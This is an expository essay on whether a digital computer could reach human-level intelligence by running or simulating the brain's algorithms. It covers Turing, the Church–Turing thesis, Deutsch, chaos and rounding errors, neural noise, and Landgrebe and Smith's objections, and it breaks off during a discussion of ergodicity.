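# Can Machines Reach Human-Level Intelligence? The Argument That Brain Algorithms Can Run on Chips

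## The argument that a computer could do what a brain does

Human-level artificial intelligence is the ability of a machine to do the range of cognitive work that people do, at least as well as capable people do. That work includes proving theorems, inventing tools, planning a harvest and persuading a stranger. Since the first electronic computers were built in the 1940s, people have disagreed about whether a machine could ever do all of it. The most common argument that one could starts from the human brain, a physical object that already does this work. If the brain does it by processing information, and a computer can process information in the same way, then a computer could do it too.

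Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI, put the idea to graduates of the University of Toronto on 6 June 2025, in a speech that Shimabukuro (2025) and The Decoder both covered. "The brain is a biological computer", he told them, so why should a digital one not do the same things? So short a version hides the places where someone might disagree. Written out, the argument has four premises:

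1. Human abilities are the product of the brain working together with its body.
2. The brain obeys ordinary physical law.
3. What the brain contributes to those abilities is information processing.
4. A universal computer can carry out any such processing.

It follows that a fast enough chip, with the right program and suitable inputs and outputs, would have the same abilities. Much of the dispute concerns premises 3 and 4, which depend on terms with exact meanings in computer science.

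### Algorithms and universal machines

An algorithm is a definite procedure for turning inputs into outputs. It may use randomness, store memories and change its own parameters. For example, one simple algorithm moves a date forward by one day. It adds one to the day. If the result exceeds the length of the month, it sets the day back to 1 and goes to the next month; after December, it returns to January and adds one to the year. February has 29 days if the year is divisible by 4, unless it is a century year not divisible by 400.

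A phone carries out these steps with transistors. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who defends the argument in *The brain is a machine that runs an algorithm*, points out that certain watches carry them out with gears and stay correct for centuries. Both devices move from 28 February to 29 February in 2028, and from 28 February to 1 March in 2027. Gears and transistors differ in speed and in how they fail, but the resulting date depends only on the steps. The same process can run in different materials, which philosophers call medium independence.

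The watch runs an algorithm without having separate hardware and software. The shape and arrangement of its parts determine its one procedure, and nobody can load another. So the brain could also be running an algorithm even though it lacks that separation, contrary to a common objection.

A general-purpose computer, by contrast, can follow any procedure that someone writes down for it. The standard account of what this means comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, who described an idealised computer with unlimited memory in 1936. This computer, now called a Turing machine, has a tape divided into squares, each blank or holding a symbol, and a control unit that is always in one of a finite number of states. At each step the machine reads one square. What it reads and its current state determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters next. For example, to add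 one to a binary number, the machine starts at the right-hand digit. As long as it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. When it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. This changes 1011 (eleven) to 1100 (twelve).

Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can take a description of any other Turing machine as part of their input and work out step by step what that machine would do. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, explained why ordinary digital computers can do this too, given enough memory and speed. Any machine that moves from one definite state to another has a table that gives its next state for each present state and input. A computer loaded with that table can look up each move and print the same answers. Turing added that electricity has no theoretical importance here, since Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, planned in the nineteenth century but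 never completed, would have been a universal computer made of wheels and cards.

The Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything a person could work out by following a fixed procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists four conditions on such a procedure: its instructions are exact and finite in number, they give the result in a finite number of steps, a person could carry them out with only paper and pencil, and they require no insight or ingenuity. Because the thesis ties an informal idea to a mathematical one, logicians have mostly supported it with evidence rather than proof. The evidence is strong, because Church, Turing and others defined "computable" in very different ways, and every definition picked out exactly the same class of functions. Turing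 also proved that some exactly stated problems lie outside this class, so even a universal computer cannot solve every problem.

The Church–Turing thesis concerns people who follow procedures. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that nothing in it shows the activity of neurons to be a computation. Anyone who applies the thesis to the brain must first establish, on other grounds, that the brain computes. The philosopher Jack Copeland named the mistake of skipping this step the Church–Turing fallacy, and Byrnes comes close to it when he cites the thesis to support his claim that a computer could stand in for a brain. A defender of premise 4 must therefore either make an independent case for premise 3 or rely on the physical Church–Turing thesis. This stronger thesis holds that a computer can calculate the behaviour of any physical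 system to any chosen accuracy, and it needs a defence from physics.

None of this concerns the time or other resources a computation needs. A task is computable if some Turing machine can carry it out, however long it takes. It is tractable if the resources needed also grow slowly enough with the size of the task to be feasible in practice. The truth-table test in logic, which checks whether a formula is true whichever of its variables are true, is computable but quickly becomes infeasible. Each extra variable doubles the number of rows, so three variables need 8 rows and a hundred need about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine that checked a billion billion rows a second would take about 40,000 years. Brains act in seconds, so whatever they run is evidently feasible for neurons. That doesn't establish that it is also feasible for chips, which the words "fast enough" in the conclusion assume.

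### Byrnes's replacement claim

Premise 3 would tell us nothing about brains if "information processing" covered anything that changes according to rules, because a stomach would then process information too. Byrnes answers this objection with a thought experiment. Some neurons in the central nervous system do a physical or chemical job at its edge, such as detecting light or making muscles contract. He estimates that these are about 0.2% of the neurons, and most are the roughly 200 million cells of the two retinas. He imagines removing the other 99.8% and linking the remaining neurons by radio to a computer outside the body. Byrnes holds that if the computer were fast enough and ran the right program, this person would be just as competent as before, and just as able to survive and have descendants.

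In Byrnes's view, the brain's output to the rest of the body consists almost wholly of signals, so a device that sent the right signals at the right times would do the brain's job. The same is not true of a spleen, a lung or a muscle. A computer can calculate how much oxygen should pass from the air into the blood, but the calculation moves no oxygen, and a radio signal cannot concentrate urine or grind food. The premise would be false of the brain too if neurons contributed to human abilities in some way that no signal could replace.

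The 0.2% figure is rough, but the contrast with the spleen would be just as sharp at 2%. A more serious limit is that nobody has performed the operation, so the thought experiment makes premises 3 and 4 precise without giving evidence for them. Byrnes offers two kinds of evidence. First, scientists have measured neurons and synapses for a very long time and found nothing at odds with ordinary physics and chemistry, which supports premise 2. Second, psychedelic drugs, which are small molecules that bind to receptors on neurons, can transform a person's beliefs and perceptions. This supports premise 1 but helps less with premise 3, because a critic who thinks the brain's chemistry matters in its own right would also expect drugs to have large effects.

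Byrnes briefly addresses three features of brains that strike many people as unlike an algorithm. Brains are noisy, but algorithms can use random numbers. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard statistical method, works by taking random steps. Brains rewire themselves, but an algorithm can do different calculations under different circumstances. Brains depend on a body, but algorithms have inputs and outputs. These replies show that noise, plasticity and a body are compatible with running an algorithm, but not that anyone could write a program that handled all three as well as a brain does.

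In the comments under the essay, one reader objected that engineers begin with a formal description and build a machine to fit it, whereas evolution began with no description at all. Byrnes replied that the eye forms images by the same optics as a camera, although nobody drew a design for its lens first. Another reader complained that the word "algorithm" suggests that the brain computes the way a computer does, which the replacement claim does not show. That complaint is fair, but it does not defeat the argument, because a program could match the brain's outputs by steps quite unlike the brain's own. Byrnes also believes that algorithms textbooks will one day contain the principles by which the brain works, but the four premises do not require this.

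### From logical neurons to symbol systems

The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts were the first to describe the brain in terms of the modern theory of computation, in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (1943). They assumed that a neuron either fires or does not, and that it fires when enough of its inputs fire together and no inhibitory input does. Under these assumptions, a neuron with two inputs computes "and" if it needs both to fire, and "or" if one is enough.

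McCulloch and Pitts used a sensory illusion as their worked example. A cold object feels hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but only cold if it touches for longer. They designed a small net that behaves this way. Its "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor fired one step earlier, or if the cold receptor fired three steps earlier and then stopped. Its "cold" neuron fires only if the cold receptor fired on both of the last two steps.

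McCulloch and Pitts also proved that a net whose connections change with experience has an equivalent net with fixed connections and loops. They warned that this equivalence was formal and did not explain how real neurons learn. They proved, too, that nets with a tape attached can compute exactly what Turing machines can. Piccinini judges that their theory of the brain was not empirically plausible even in 1943. Their proofs show that simple neuron-like parts are enough for computation, but not whether real neurons are such parts.

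Turing (1951) made the full argument in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk broadcast on BBC radio on 15 May 1951. He said that a digital computer can replace any rival calculating machine, meaning any machine that takes in data and later prints out results, but not a bulldozer, a steam engine or a telescope. If brains are calculating machines in this sense, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain. Byrnes uses the spleen to make the same contrast that Turing made with the bulldozer.

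Turing also listed the assumptions that a critic could reasonably challenge. One was that the brain's behaviour could be predicted by calculation, at least in principle. The physicist Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy ruled this out. Another was that the computer would have enough speed and storage. Turing guessed that it would have to be at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer. The year before, he had put that computer's store at about 165,000 binary digits, and a hundred times that is about two megabytes. He was more worried about the program, and compared writing it to trying to write a treatise about family life on Mars while on a desert island, with too little paper and no idea what to put on it.

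Turing had already replied, in the 1950 paper, to the worry that nerve impulses vary continuously whereas digital computers move in jumps. He compared a digital computer with a differential analyser, an analogue calculating machine whose answers are slightly inexact. The computer cannot predict exactly what the analyser will print for the value of π, but if it chooses at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable odds, a questioner would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart. By the same reasoning, a machine with a person's abilities would have to give the right sort of answer, but not necessarily the same answer as that person.

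Artificial intelligence got its name from a 1955 proposal for a summer project at Dartmouth College. Its four proposers conjectured that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it (Rapaport, 2022, *Will AI Succeed?*). Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs, went further in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975). They proposed that a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". They defined such a system as a machine that combines symbols into expressions and can create, change and destroy those expressions. By "sufficient" they meant that any large enough symbol system could show general intelligence if organised properly. By "necessary" they meant that every generally intelligent system, people included, will turn out on analysis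 to be a symbol system.

Newell and Simon called this an empirical hypothesis that could be false, and stressed that it goes far beyond the general argument from universal machines. If brains turn out to contain nothing that Newell and Simon would have recognised as symbols, their claim of necessity would fail, but premises 1 to 4 would be unaffected.

### Possible, buildable, and buildable by present methods

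People who accept all four premises can still disagree about what the argument establishes. The modest conclusion is that human-level machine intelligence is possible in principle, setting aside limits of cost, time and knowledge. Rapaport defends the weaker claim that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think AI will fail. He leaves out physical limits, and an obstacle that nobody has found could still exist.

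The premises do not establish the stronger conclusion that people can build such a machine in practice, on hardware they can afford and with a program they can find. They imply that a suitable program exists but give no method for finding it, which was Turing's difficulty on the desert island. Byrnes, in *Challenges for Safe and Beneficial Brain Like AGI*, expects that researchers will probably work out how to run brain-like algorithms on chips "sooner or later", and that the resulting machines would build knowledge, collaborate and invent tools. This forecast about research needs support beyond the argument itself.

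The strongest conclusion is that present methods will be enough, and even people who build AI have disputed it. Fortune (2026) reported that at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the AI pioneer Yann LeCun each argued that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are not a path to human-level intelligence. Hassabis described the systems of that date as "nowhere near" it. Yet in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), a conversation with James Manyika, he pointed to AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as a sign that classical computers can model many more complex systems. A person can doubt one kind of program and still be confident in computers generally, and a judgment about the models of January 2026 does not affect any of the four premises.

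These conclusions are about intelligence, meaning what a system can do. They don't address whether the system is conscious, meaning whether it has felt experience. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson combined the two questions in 1949 when he argued that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing agreed that consciousness is mysterious but did not think anyone had to solve that mystery before finding out what machines could do. Byrnes also leaves consciousness out of his essay. People can judge intelligence separately because they can inspect much of the work it produces. Rapaport observes that a computer with a program for composing in the style of Bach really does write music. Similarly, whether a proof is correct does not depend on what its author felt.

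### Where critics break the argument

The main objections deny different steps, so an answer to one of them may leave the others standing:

- Those who hold that thinking belongs to an immaterial soul deny premise 1, that the brain and body produce human abilities.
- Vitalists, who believe that living matter has powers beyond physics and chemistry, deny premise 2.
- The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus denied premise 3. He held that human skill grows out of having a body and living in a human world, and that no set of formal rules captures it.
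- The philosopher John Lucas denied premise 4. He argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems, that human mathematicians can do what no Turing machine can. Physicists and philosophers who reject the physical Church–Turing thesis also put this premise in doubt.
- Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith accept that the brain is physical but deny that anyone could produce an adequate mathematical model of it. Their target is the phrase "the right program".
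- John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules he does not understand, leaves outward ability alone. Searle denied that running a program is enough for understanding.
- Sceptics about hardware can grant every premise. They doubt that anyone could afford a chip that is "fast enough", and so they dispute only what people can build in practice.

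## Whether a digital computer can simulate the physics of a brain

If brains obey ordinary physical law, one can argue for machine intelligence without a theory of thought. A computer could calculate, moment by moment, what the matter in a brain will do next, and send the resulting signals to the body. The outward behaviour would be the same, whatever thinking consists of. This argument relies on the physical Church–Turing thesis, under which such a calculation is possible to any chosen accuracy. It does not need premise 3, that the brain contributes information processing.

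### Deutsch's principle

In the best-known formulation of the idea, the physicist David Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a single universal machine, working by finite means, can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. The simulation is perfect if the system and the simulator, prepared in corresponding ways and then measured, give results with the same statistics in every possible experiment of this kind. To work by finite means, the machine must operate in steps, each involving only a finite part of it and following a rule that someone could write down.

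Unlike the original Church–Turing thesis, Deutsch's principle also covers systems in which nobody is following a procedure, such as rivers, stars and brains, so it could be false even if the original thesis is true. Deutsch imagined a device that reports, within a set time, whether any given computer program will eventually stop. Turing proved that no Turing machine can do this for every program. A device that can is logically possible, and if a well-tested theory implied that one was also physically possible, the principle would fail.

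Deutsch therefore treated the principle as a conjecture about nature, with the same standing as the conservation of energy. No single experiment can refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and nobody could check that every one of them fails to simulate some puzzling object. Physicists instead test it indirectly, by testing particular theories and working out logically whether those theories fit the principle. Deutsch took the same view of arithmetic, arguing that pocket calculators work because the laws of physics happen to permit objects that add and multiply, which no theorem guaranteed.

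Taken literally, Deutsch's principle is too strict for an ordinary computer. In classical physics a position or a voltage varies continuously, so it has more possible values than a Turing machine has possible inputs, and the machine can only approximate such a system. Deutsch argued that a quantum computer could, as far as anyone knew, perfectly simulate any real finite system. A quantum computer finishes some tasks much sooner than a Turing machine, but it computes no function that a Turing machine cannot, and a person with enough time could work out what it will do by multiplying matrices with pencil and paper. An ordinary computer can therefore simulate any real finite system as closely as anyone likes, which is enough for the physical Church–Turing thesis.

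A direct description of 300 two-state quantum particles takes 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. So nobody will simulate a brain particle by particle in this way. Any real attempt would need a coarser description, in terms of neurons or large molecules, and Landgrebe and Smith doubt that anyone could obtain an adequate one.

### The evidence, and a strange exception

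The main evidence for the thesis is that chemists and engineers routinely use computers to approximate the equations that govern matter at the scale of a brain, and that nobody has found a physical process that computes something a Turing machine cannot. This is not proof, because the general rules of quantum theory require only that the total probability stay at 1 as an isolated system evolves. Mathematicians can write down evolutions that obey this rule but that no computer could calculate, although no known force produces one.

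In 1981, the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards published the best-known exception in classical physics. It concerns the wave equation, which describes sound and light. They constructed a starting wave that a computer can calculate to any accuracy, and proved that the wave it later becomes is not computable. The starting wave has wrinkles at ever finer scales, without end. The pattern of the wrinkles encodes the answers to a problem no computer can solve, and those answers emerge when the wave comes to a focus.

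This is unlikely to happen in a brain, which is made of molecules and so has no endlessly fine wrinkles. Heat also jostles whatever fine structure a brain does have. The result also depends on how one measures accuracy. Pour-El and Richards showed that the later wave is computable if two waves count as close when the difference between them carries little energy. They also proved that a computable start always has a computable result under the heat equation, which smooths wrinkles out. Voltage spreads along the branches of a neuron by a very similar equation. Some other exception could still matter for brains, but nobody has identified one.

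### Simulating one neuron

A simple example shows what calculating "to any chosen accuracy" involves. The leaky integrate-and-fire model treats a neuron as something like a leaky bucket. Incoming current raises the voltage across the cell's membrane while charge leaks away. When the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, and the voltage drops back to its resting level. Between spikes the voltage *V* obeys

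τ d*V*/d*t* = −(*V* − *V*<sub>rest</sub>) + *RI*

Here *V*<sub>rest</sub> is the resting voltage, *RI* is the contribution of the input current (resistance times current), and τ sets how quickly the voltage responds. In this example, τ is 20 milliseconds, *V*<sub>rest</sub> is −70 millivolts, *RI* is 20 millivolts and the threshold is −55 millivolts. Without a threshold, the voltage would rise from −70 towards −50 millivolts but never reach it.

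This equation is easy to solve exactly. The gap between the voltage and −50 millivolts starts at 20 millivolts and shrinks as 20e<sup>−*t*/20</sup>. The neuron fires when the gap reaches 5 millivolts, so e<sup>−*t*/20</sup> = 1/4 and *t* = 20 ln 4, or about 27.73 milliseconds.

A computer can find nearly the same answer without solving the equation. It works out how fast the voltage is changing now, assumes that the rate will hold for one short step, and repeats. With steps of 1 millisecond, the first step adds (1/20) × 20 = 1 millivolt and takes the voltage to −69. The pull is now 19 millivolts instead of 20, so the second step adds 0.95 and gives −68.05. After 27 steps the voltage is −55.007, just short of the threshold, and the model neuron fires on step 28. Shorter steps bring the answer closer:

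| Step length | Simulated firing time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 25 ms | 2.7 ms |
| 1 ms | 28 ms | 0.27 ms |
| 0.1 ms | 27.7 ms | 0.03 ms |
| 0.01 ms | 27.72 ms | 0.006 ms |

Using more steps makes the error smaller. The same method works for more realistic models, such as the equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the flow of ions through a neuron's membrane. A realistic model needs more than a fixed threshold. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, a review of theories that give the brain's electric fields a role in experience, notes that spike thresholds fluctuate rapidly in awake animals.

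The model neuron may also be easier to simulate than a brain, because its errors shrink over time. If the simulation starts 1 millivolt too high, the error falls to 0.37 millivolts after 20 milliseconds. In other systems small errors grow, and the most interesting objections to digital simulation are based on this growth.

### Brain waves and analogue computation

A digital computer stores each quantity as one of a finite set of numbers. An analogue machine represents a number with a physical quantity, such as a voltage or the height of a water column, and computes through physical changes in that quantity. In 2026 the MIT neuroscientists Earl Miller, Scott Brincat and Jefferson Roy argued in a review in *The Journal of Neuroscience* that thought depends on analogue computation by travelling waves of electrical activity (summarised in Orenstein (2026), *Cognition and consciousness arise from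 analog computations, says new theory*). Their preprint *Analog Cognition and Consciousness* is among the readings listed in PSW Science's *The 2,537th Meeting of the Society*.

Many neurons belong to several networks at once, and a brain has to switch between networks in a fraction of a second, much faster than it can rewire its synapses. Miller and his colleagues think brain waves do the switching. In their theory, relatively slow alpha and beta waves carry memories and goals. These waves travel across the cortex like moving stencils and determine where and when faster gamma waves can process sensory information. The waves arise from the firing of neurons, but the Picower Institute, where the three work, says that Miller's laboratory has also found evidence that the waves' electric fields directly influence the firing.

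The analogue arithmetic happens where waves meet. According to another account from the Picower Institute, two colliding waves can represent any value between plus and minus the sum of their heights, depending on their timing. Two waves of height 1 add up to 2 when both are at their crests and cancel to 0 when one is at its crest and the other at its trough. If one is at its crest and the other is a sixth of a cycle away from its own, the total is 1.5.

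Miller calls this a theory and says that his laboratory has not yet shown directly that such computations take place. Even if they do, a digital computer can also add 1 and 0.5, and researchers already use digital computers to study these waves. *A hierarchical multiscale model of forward and backward alpha-band traveling waves* (2025) simulates alpha waves of the kind that scalp electrodes record. *The goo that binds us*, which argues that the brain's electric fields matter for thought, draws much of its evidence from detailed computer models, in which fields of 1 to 5 millivolts per millimetre shift the timing of spikes by 1 to 3 milliseconds. Such models leave out a great deal, but if fields and waves are important, a simulation should include them.

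The MIT group's own case for analogue computation is about speed and energy. Interfering waves carry out many calculations at once, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. A digital copy could therefore be slow or use a lot of energy, but that would not make it impossible in principle.

### Highfield's objection

The science writer Roger Highfield makes a stronger claim in *Digital machines can't even simulate simple chaos faithfully* (2026). He argues that if the brain is analogue, digital machines may be unable to simulate its activity faithfully, because brains are full of feedback and chaos, and digital simulations of chaos can go badly wrong.

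Highfield writes about consciousness rather than intelligence. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) sorts objections to conscious machines by what each one denies. One objection is that a conscious mind does something no Turing machine can compute. Another is that consciousness requires analogue processing, which a digital machine can emulate but not carry out. Someone who holds the second view could still expect the emulation to give the right answers. Highfield's evidence about chaos is relevant to intelligence only if it means that the emulation would give wrong answers.

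Every digital computer rounds numbers, and in a chaotic system, tiny differences in the starting state grow until they change everything about the later state. Highfield recalls how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz ran into this in 1961, when he restarted a weather simulation with rounded numbers from a printout and the simulated weather soon bore no resemblance to the first run.

### The doubling map

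Highfield relies on a result from Boghosian, Coveney and Wang (2019), in *A New Pathology in the Simulation of Chaotic Dynamical Systems*. They studied one of the simplest chaotic systems, which multiplies a number between 0 and 1 by a fixed number, drops the whole-number part, and repeats. When the multiplier is 2, mathematicians call this the doubling map.

In binary notation, doubling a number moves all its digits one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the first digit. A computer that keeps only four binary digits and starts from 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal, produces the sequence 0.6875, 0.375, 0.75, 0.5, 0. After four steps it has used up all its digits, and every later value is zero.

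Under the true map, one third goes to two thirds, then back to one third, for ever. The four-digit computer cannot reproduce this cycle, because one third in binary is 0.010101…, which never ends. The computer rounds it to 0.0101 and reaches zero four steps later. A typical starting number has digits that never end and never fall into a repeating pattern. Its orbit, the sequence of values it passes through, never settles and visits equal-sized parts of the interval equally often. The long-run average of that orbit is one half, while the computer's is zero.

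Real computers keep more digits, but that only delays the collapse. Their standard number formats, called floating-point, keep a fixed number of digits. Single precision stores 23 binary digits after the leading one, and Boghosian and colleagues put the collapse at 23 steps. Double precision stores 52 and lasts about 52 steps. Boghosian told Tufts Now (2019) that computing in base three would not solve the problem, and neither would a quantum computer that still used floating-point numbers. Coveney concluded that chaotic systems are "richer than any digital computer can capture".

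That is right for a fixed number of digits and unlimited time, but the physical Church–Turing thesis does not fix the number of digits in advance. To find where a true orbit will be after 1,000 doublings, with an error below one thousandth, a computer needs the first 1,010 binary digits of the starting number, which any laptop can store. A longer run needs roughly one more digit for each extra step, and a Turing machine has unlimited tape to store them. However, nobody could supply the starting state of a real object to 1,010 binary digits, because no instrument measures anything remotely that finely.

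### When the averages go wrong too

Scientists who simulate chaotic systems have long accepted that they can follow an exact path only briefly, so they hope to get the averages right instead. A weather model might predict the average July temperature in Leeds ten years from now, but not the temperature at noon on a particular day. In a set of lecture slides, Coveney (2019) recommended doing this by running a simulation many times and averaging the results over time and across runs.

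The 2019 paper is troubling because it found that the averages can also be wrong. There are only about a billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, so Boghosian and colleagues could trace where every one ends up. This gave them the result of an ideal simulation, with every possible starting point and unlimited time. The averages were nearly right for odd whole-number multipliers, but the errors were larger for fractions, reaching about 7.5% with a multiplier of 3/2 and 14% with 4/3. A 14% error is in one way worse than a collapse to zero, because nobody would notice it.

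This happens because a computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a computed path must eventually return to a number it has already visited and repeat from there. With a multiplier of 3/2, the billion starting values all end up in just ten repeating cycles, the longest of which has 11,050 steps, while the true system has infinitely many cycles. A standard theorem, the shadowing lemma, gives some reassurance because it guarantees that a computed path in certain chaotic systems always stays close to some true path. But Boghosian and colleagues point out that this true path may be unusual, with averages unlike those of the system as a whole.

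It is unclear how far this applies to brains. Boghosian and colleagues expect worse errors in more complex systems and doubt that extra digits would help. They are clearly right that extra digits don't help with the doubling map. But their results for fractional multipliers suggest that extra digits might help there, because the errors were smallest where the computer's longest cycle was longest, and more digits should produce longer cycles. The Science Museum's *The problem with digital computers* says that more work is needed on how much the problem matters.

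Coveney has since helped do some of that work. In 2023 he, Milan Klöwer, Adam Paxton and Tim Palmer tested the same family of maps with several number formats. Higher precision improved the simulations, and in double precision the cycles were typically too long to matter. In a simplified model of the atmosphere, the length of the cycles grew exponentially with the number of variables. A brain has an enormous number of variables, so this evidence suggests that its complexity would make the cycles less of a problem. Coveney and his colleagues left open how far even a high-precision simulation departs from the exact solution.

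Klöwer and his colleagues also found that rounding up or down at random stopped the computer from getting stuck in a cycle, even at low precision. The doubling map shows why. Each doubling leaves the last place empty, and an ordinary computer fills it with a zero. If the computer instead picks 0 or 1 with equal probability, 0.1011 becomes either 0.0110 or 0.0111, and the sequence never settles into a cycle. In the long run it visits all sixteen four-digit values equally often, and with 23 digits its average differs from one half by less than one ten-millionth. The program no longer follows the orbit of its starting number, but it behaves just as a typical orbit does.

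### Noise in real neurons

Random events of this kind happen all the time in the brain. Heat keeps molecules in random motion, and a neuron is small enough to be affected. In 1994 Christina Allen and Charles Stevens reported that at single synapses in the hippocampus, a region important for memory, more than half of arriving spikes produced no response in the receiving cell.

Despite the noise, neurons can time their spikes precisely. In a 1995 paper, Zachary Mainen and Terrence Sejnowski reported injecting the same current repeatedly into neurons in slices of rat cortex. Spike timing varied between trials when the current was constant, but when it fluctuated, as natural input does, the neurons repeated their spikes to within less than a millisecond. A simulation may therefore have to get timing right to a fraction of a millisecond, but a computer can handle time steps of 0.1 or 0.01 milliseconds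 without much difficulty.

Noise also spreads between neurons. In 2010 Michael London and colleagues estimated, from recordings in living rats, that one extra spike in a cortical neuron causes about 28 extra spikes among the neurons it connects to. They calculated that this amplification makes a cortical neuron's voltage fluctuate by roughly 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts, independently of what the animal is sensing. Single-precision values near −70 millivolts are about 0.000008 millivolts apart, so the brain's noise is hundreds of thousands of times larger than the computer's rounding.

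Cortex is probably chaotic in something like Highfield's sense, and a digital copy of a particular brain would soon diverge from the original. The original would also diverge from its own earlier activity if someone could return it to the same state and let it run again. A woman who works out 17 × 24 on Monday and again on Tuesday gets 408 both times, although no two of her patterns of spikes are the same, so her skill cannot depend on repeating one exact pattern. Turing's point about the differential analyser applies here. A machine with her skill must give the right sort of answer, but its activity needs to match hers only as closely as her activity on one day matches her activity on the other.

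That standard is looser than copying a trajectory, but not trivial. The simulation has to reproduce rare events as well as averages, because a simulated mathematician who usually behaved normally but never had an unusual idea would be a bad copy. Small, steady errors like those Boghosian and colleagues found could add up in a system that learns for years. Engineers can check for this by rerunning the simulation with more digits and smaller steps to see whether the behaviour changes.

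A second complication is that some of what looks like noise may be a signal that nobody has recorded. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience* interprets the fluctuating thresholds as a sign that neurons receive inputs other than the usual synaptic ones, and suggests electric fields as the likely source. If so, a model that replaced the fluctuations with random numbers would lose the effect of those inputs. A better model would include them, and the computer could still run it.

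### What would defeat the reply

The reply from noise would fail if some human ability depended on unlimited precision. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that an idealised neural network can compute things no Turing machine can, provided its connection strengths are real numbers with infinitely many exact digits. The digits of a single connection strength can hold an infinite table of answers, which the network reads as needed. Deutsch mentions a similar idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who showed how the answers to undecidable mathematical questions could lie in the first digits of a physical constant. If the connection strengths are fractions instead, Siegelmann and Sontag's networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can.

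Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved in 1998 that even a very small amount of noise removes the extra power of such analogue networks and reduces them to finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states and no tape. A digital computer with enough memory can imitate any finite automaton. The proof covers networks of noisy spiking neurons, but it assumes noise of a particular mathematical form, which real neural noise may not fit exactly.

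A critic who wanted to revive the analogue objection would need to identify a quantity in the brain that noise does not blur, and show that people think worse when its far decimal places change. Roger Penrose's proposal that brains exploit undiscovered, non-computable physics is one attempt to find something like this. Ordinary experience gives little reason to expect such a quantity. Body temperature drifts by about half a degree over a normal day, which alters every ion channel in the brain by far more than a rounding error would, yet people can still do arithmetic throughout the day.

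## Whether an accurate model of a brain could ever be obtained

A computer can simulate a brain only if someone supplies a description of that brain. Jobst Landgrebe, the founder of a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will ever have an adequate one. They made this case in the second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025; first edition 2022) and defended it in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). Theirs is the most developed current argument that human-level machine intelligence is impossible.

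Landgrebe and Smith are strict materialists, who call their view "nomological monism", and they do not claim that a brain's workings would be uncomputable if someone knew them. They argue that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate model of it. They hold that no such model is available for a human organism living in a natural and social world, and that faster hardware would make no difference.

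### Complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, contrast complex systems with what they call logic systems. Equations describe a logic system almost exactly, with errors about as small as measurement errors. Cars, computers and the orbits of the planets are logic systems. So are trained neural networks, because they are algorithms running on computers. The weather, animals and human conversations are complex systems.

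A physicist can describe a swinging pendulum by its angle and speed, and this list of variables stays the same over time. Every mathematical model assumes a phase space, which is the set of all combinations of values that a system's variables can take. In a complex system, the list of variables itself changes. For example, a child who learns to swim or play tag starts to behave in ways that no earlier list covered. Complex systems also depend on context, as when a housefly becomes erratic behind a window pane. They are also non-ergodic, a technical property that much of the argument depends on. The book adds four more features: parts that interact differently according to their kind, several physical forces acting at once, a supply of energy from outside, and chaos.

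Complex systems are certainly hard to model. But Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, points out that Landgrebe and Smith's book comes close to defining a complex system as one that nobody can model well enough to make reliable predictions. On that definition, it is trivially true that complex systems can't be modelled that well. Landgrebe and Smith would then have to prove that the brain is a complex system in the respects that matter for intelligence.

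### Ergodicity and the gamble

A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. If *X*(*t*) is the quantity of interest and E[*X*] is its average over all possible runs, then in an ergodic process

(1/*T*) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *X*(*t*) d*t* → E[*X*] as *T* grows without limit

Rolling a die is ergodic in this sense, because the average will be near 3.5 whether one person rolls 10,000 times or 10,000 people roll once each.

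Landgrebe and Smith take their example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so average wealth across all possible players grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once ends up with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original stake, a loss of about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100 and plays 100 rounds, the average over all possible sequences of tosses is about £13,150, because a few sequences produce enormous winnings. But the median player ends up with 52 pence, and only about one player in seven is ahead.

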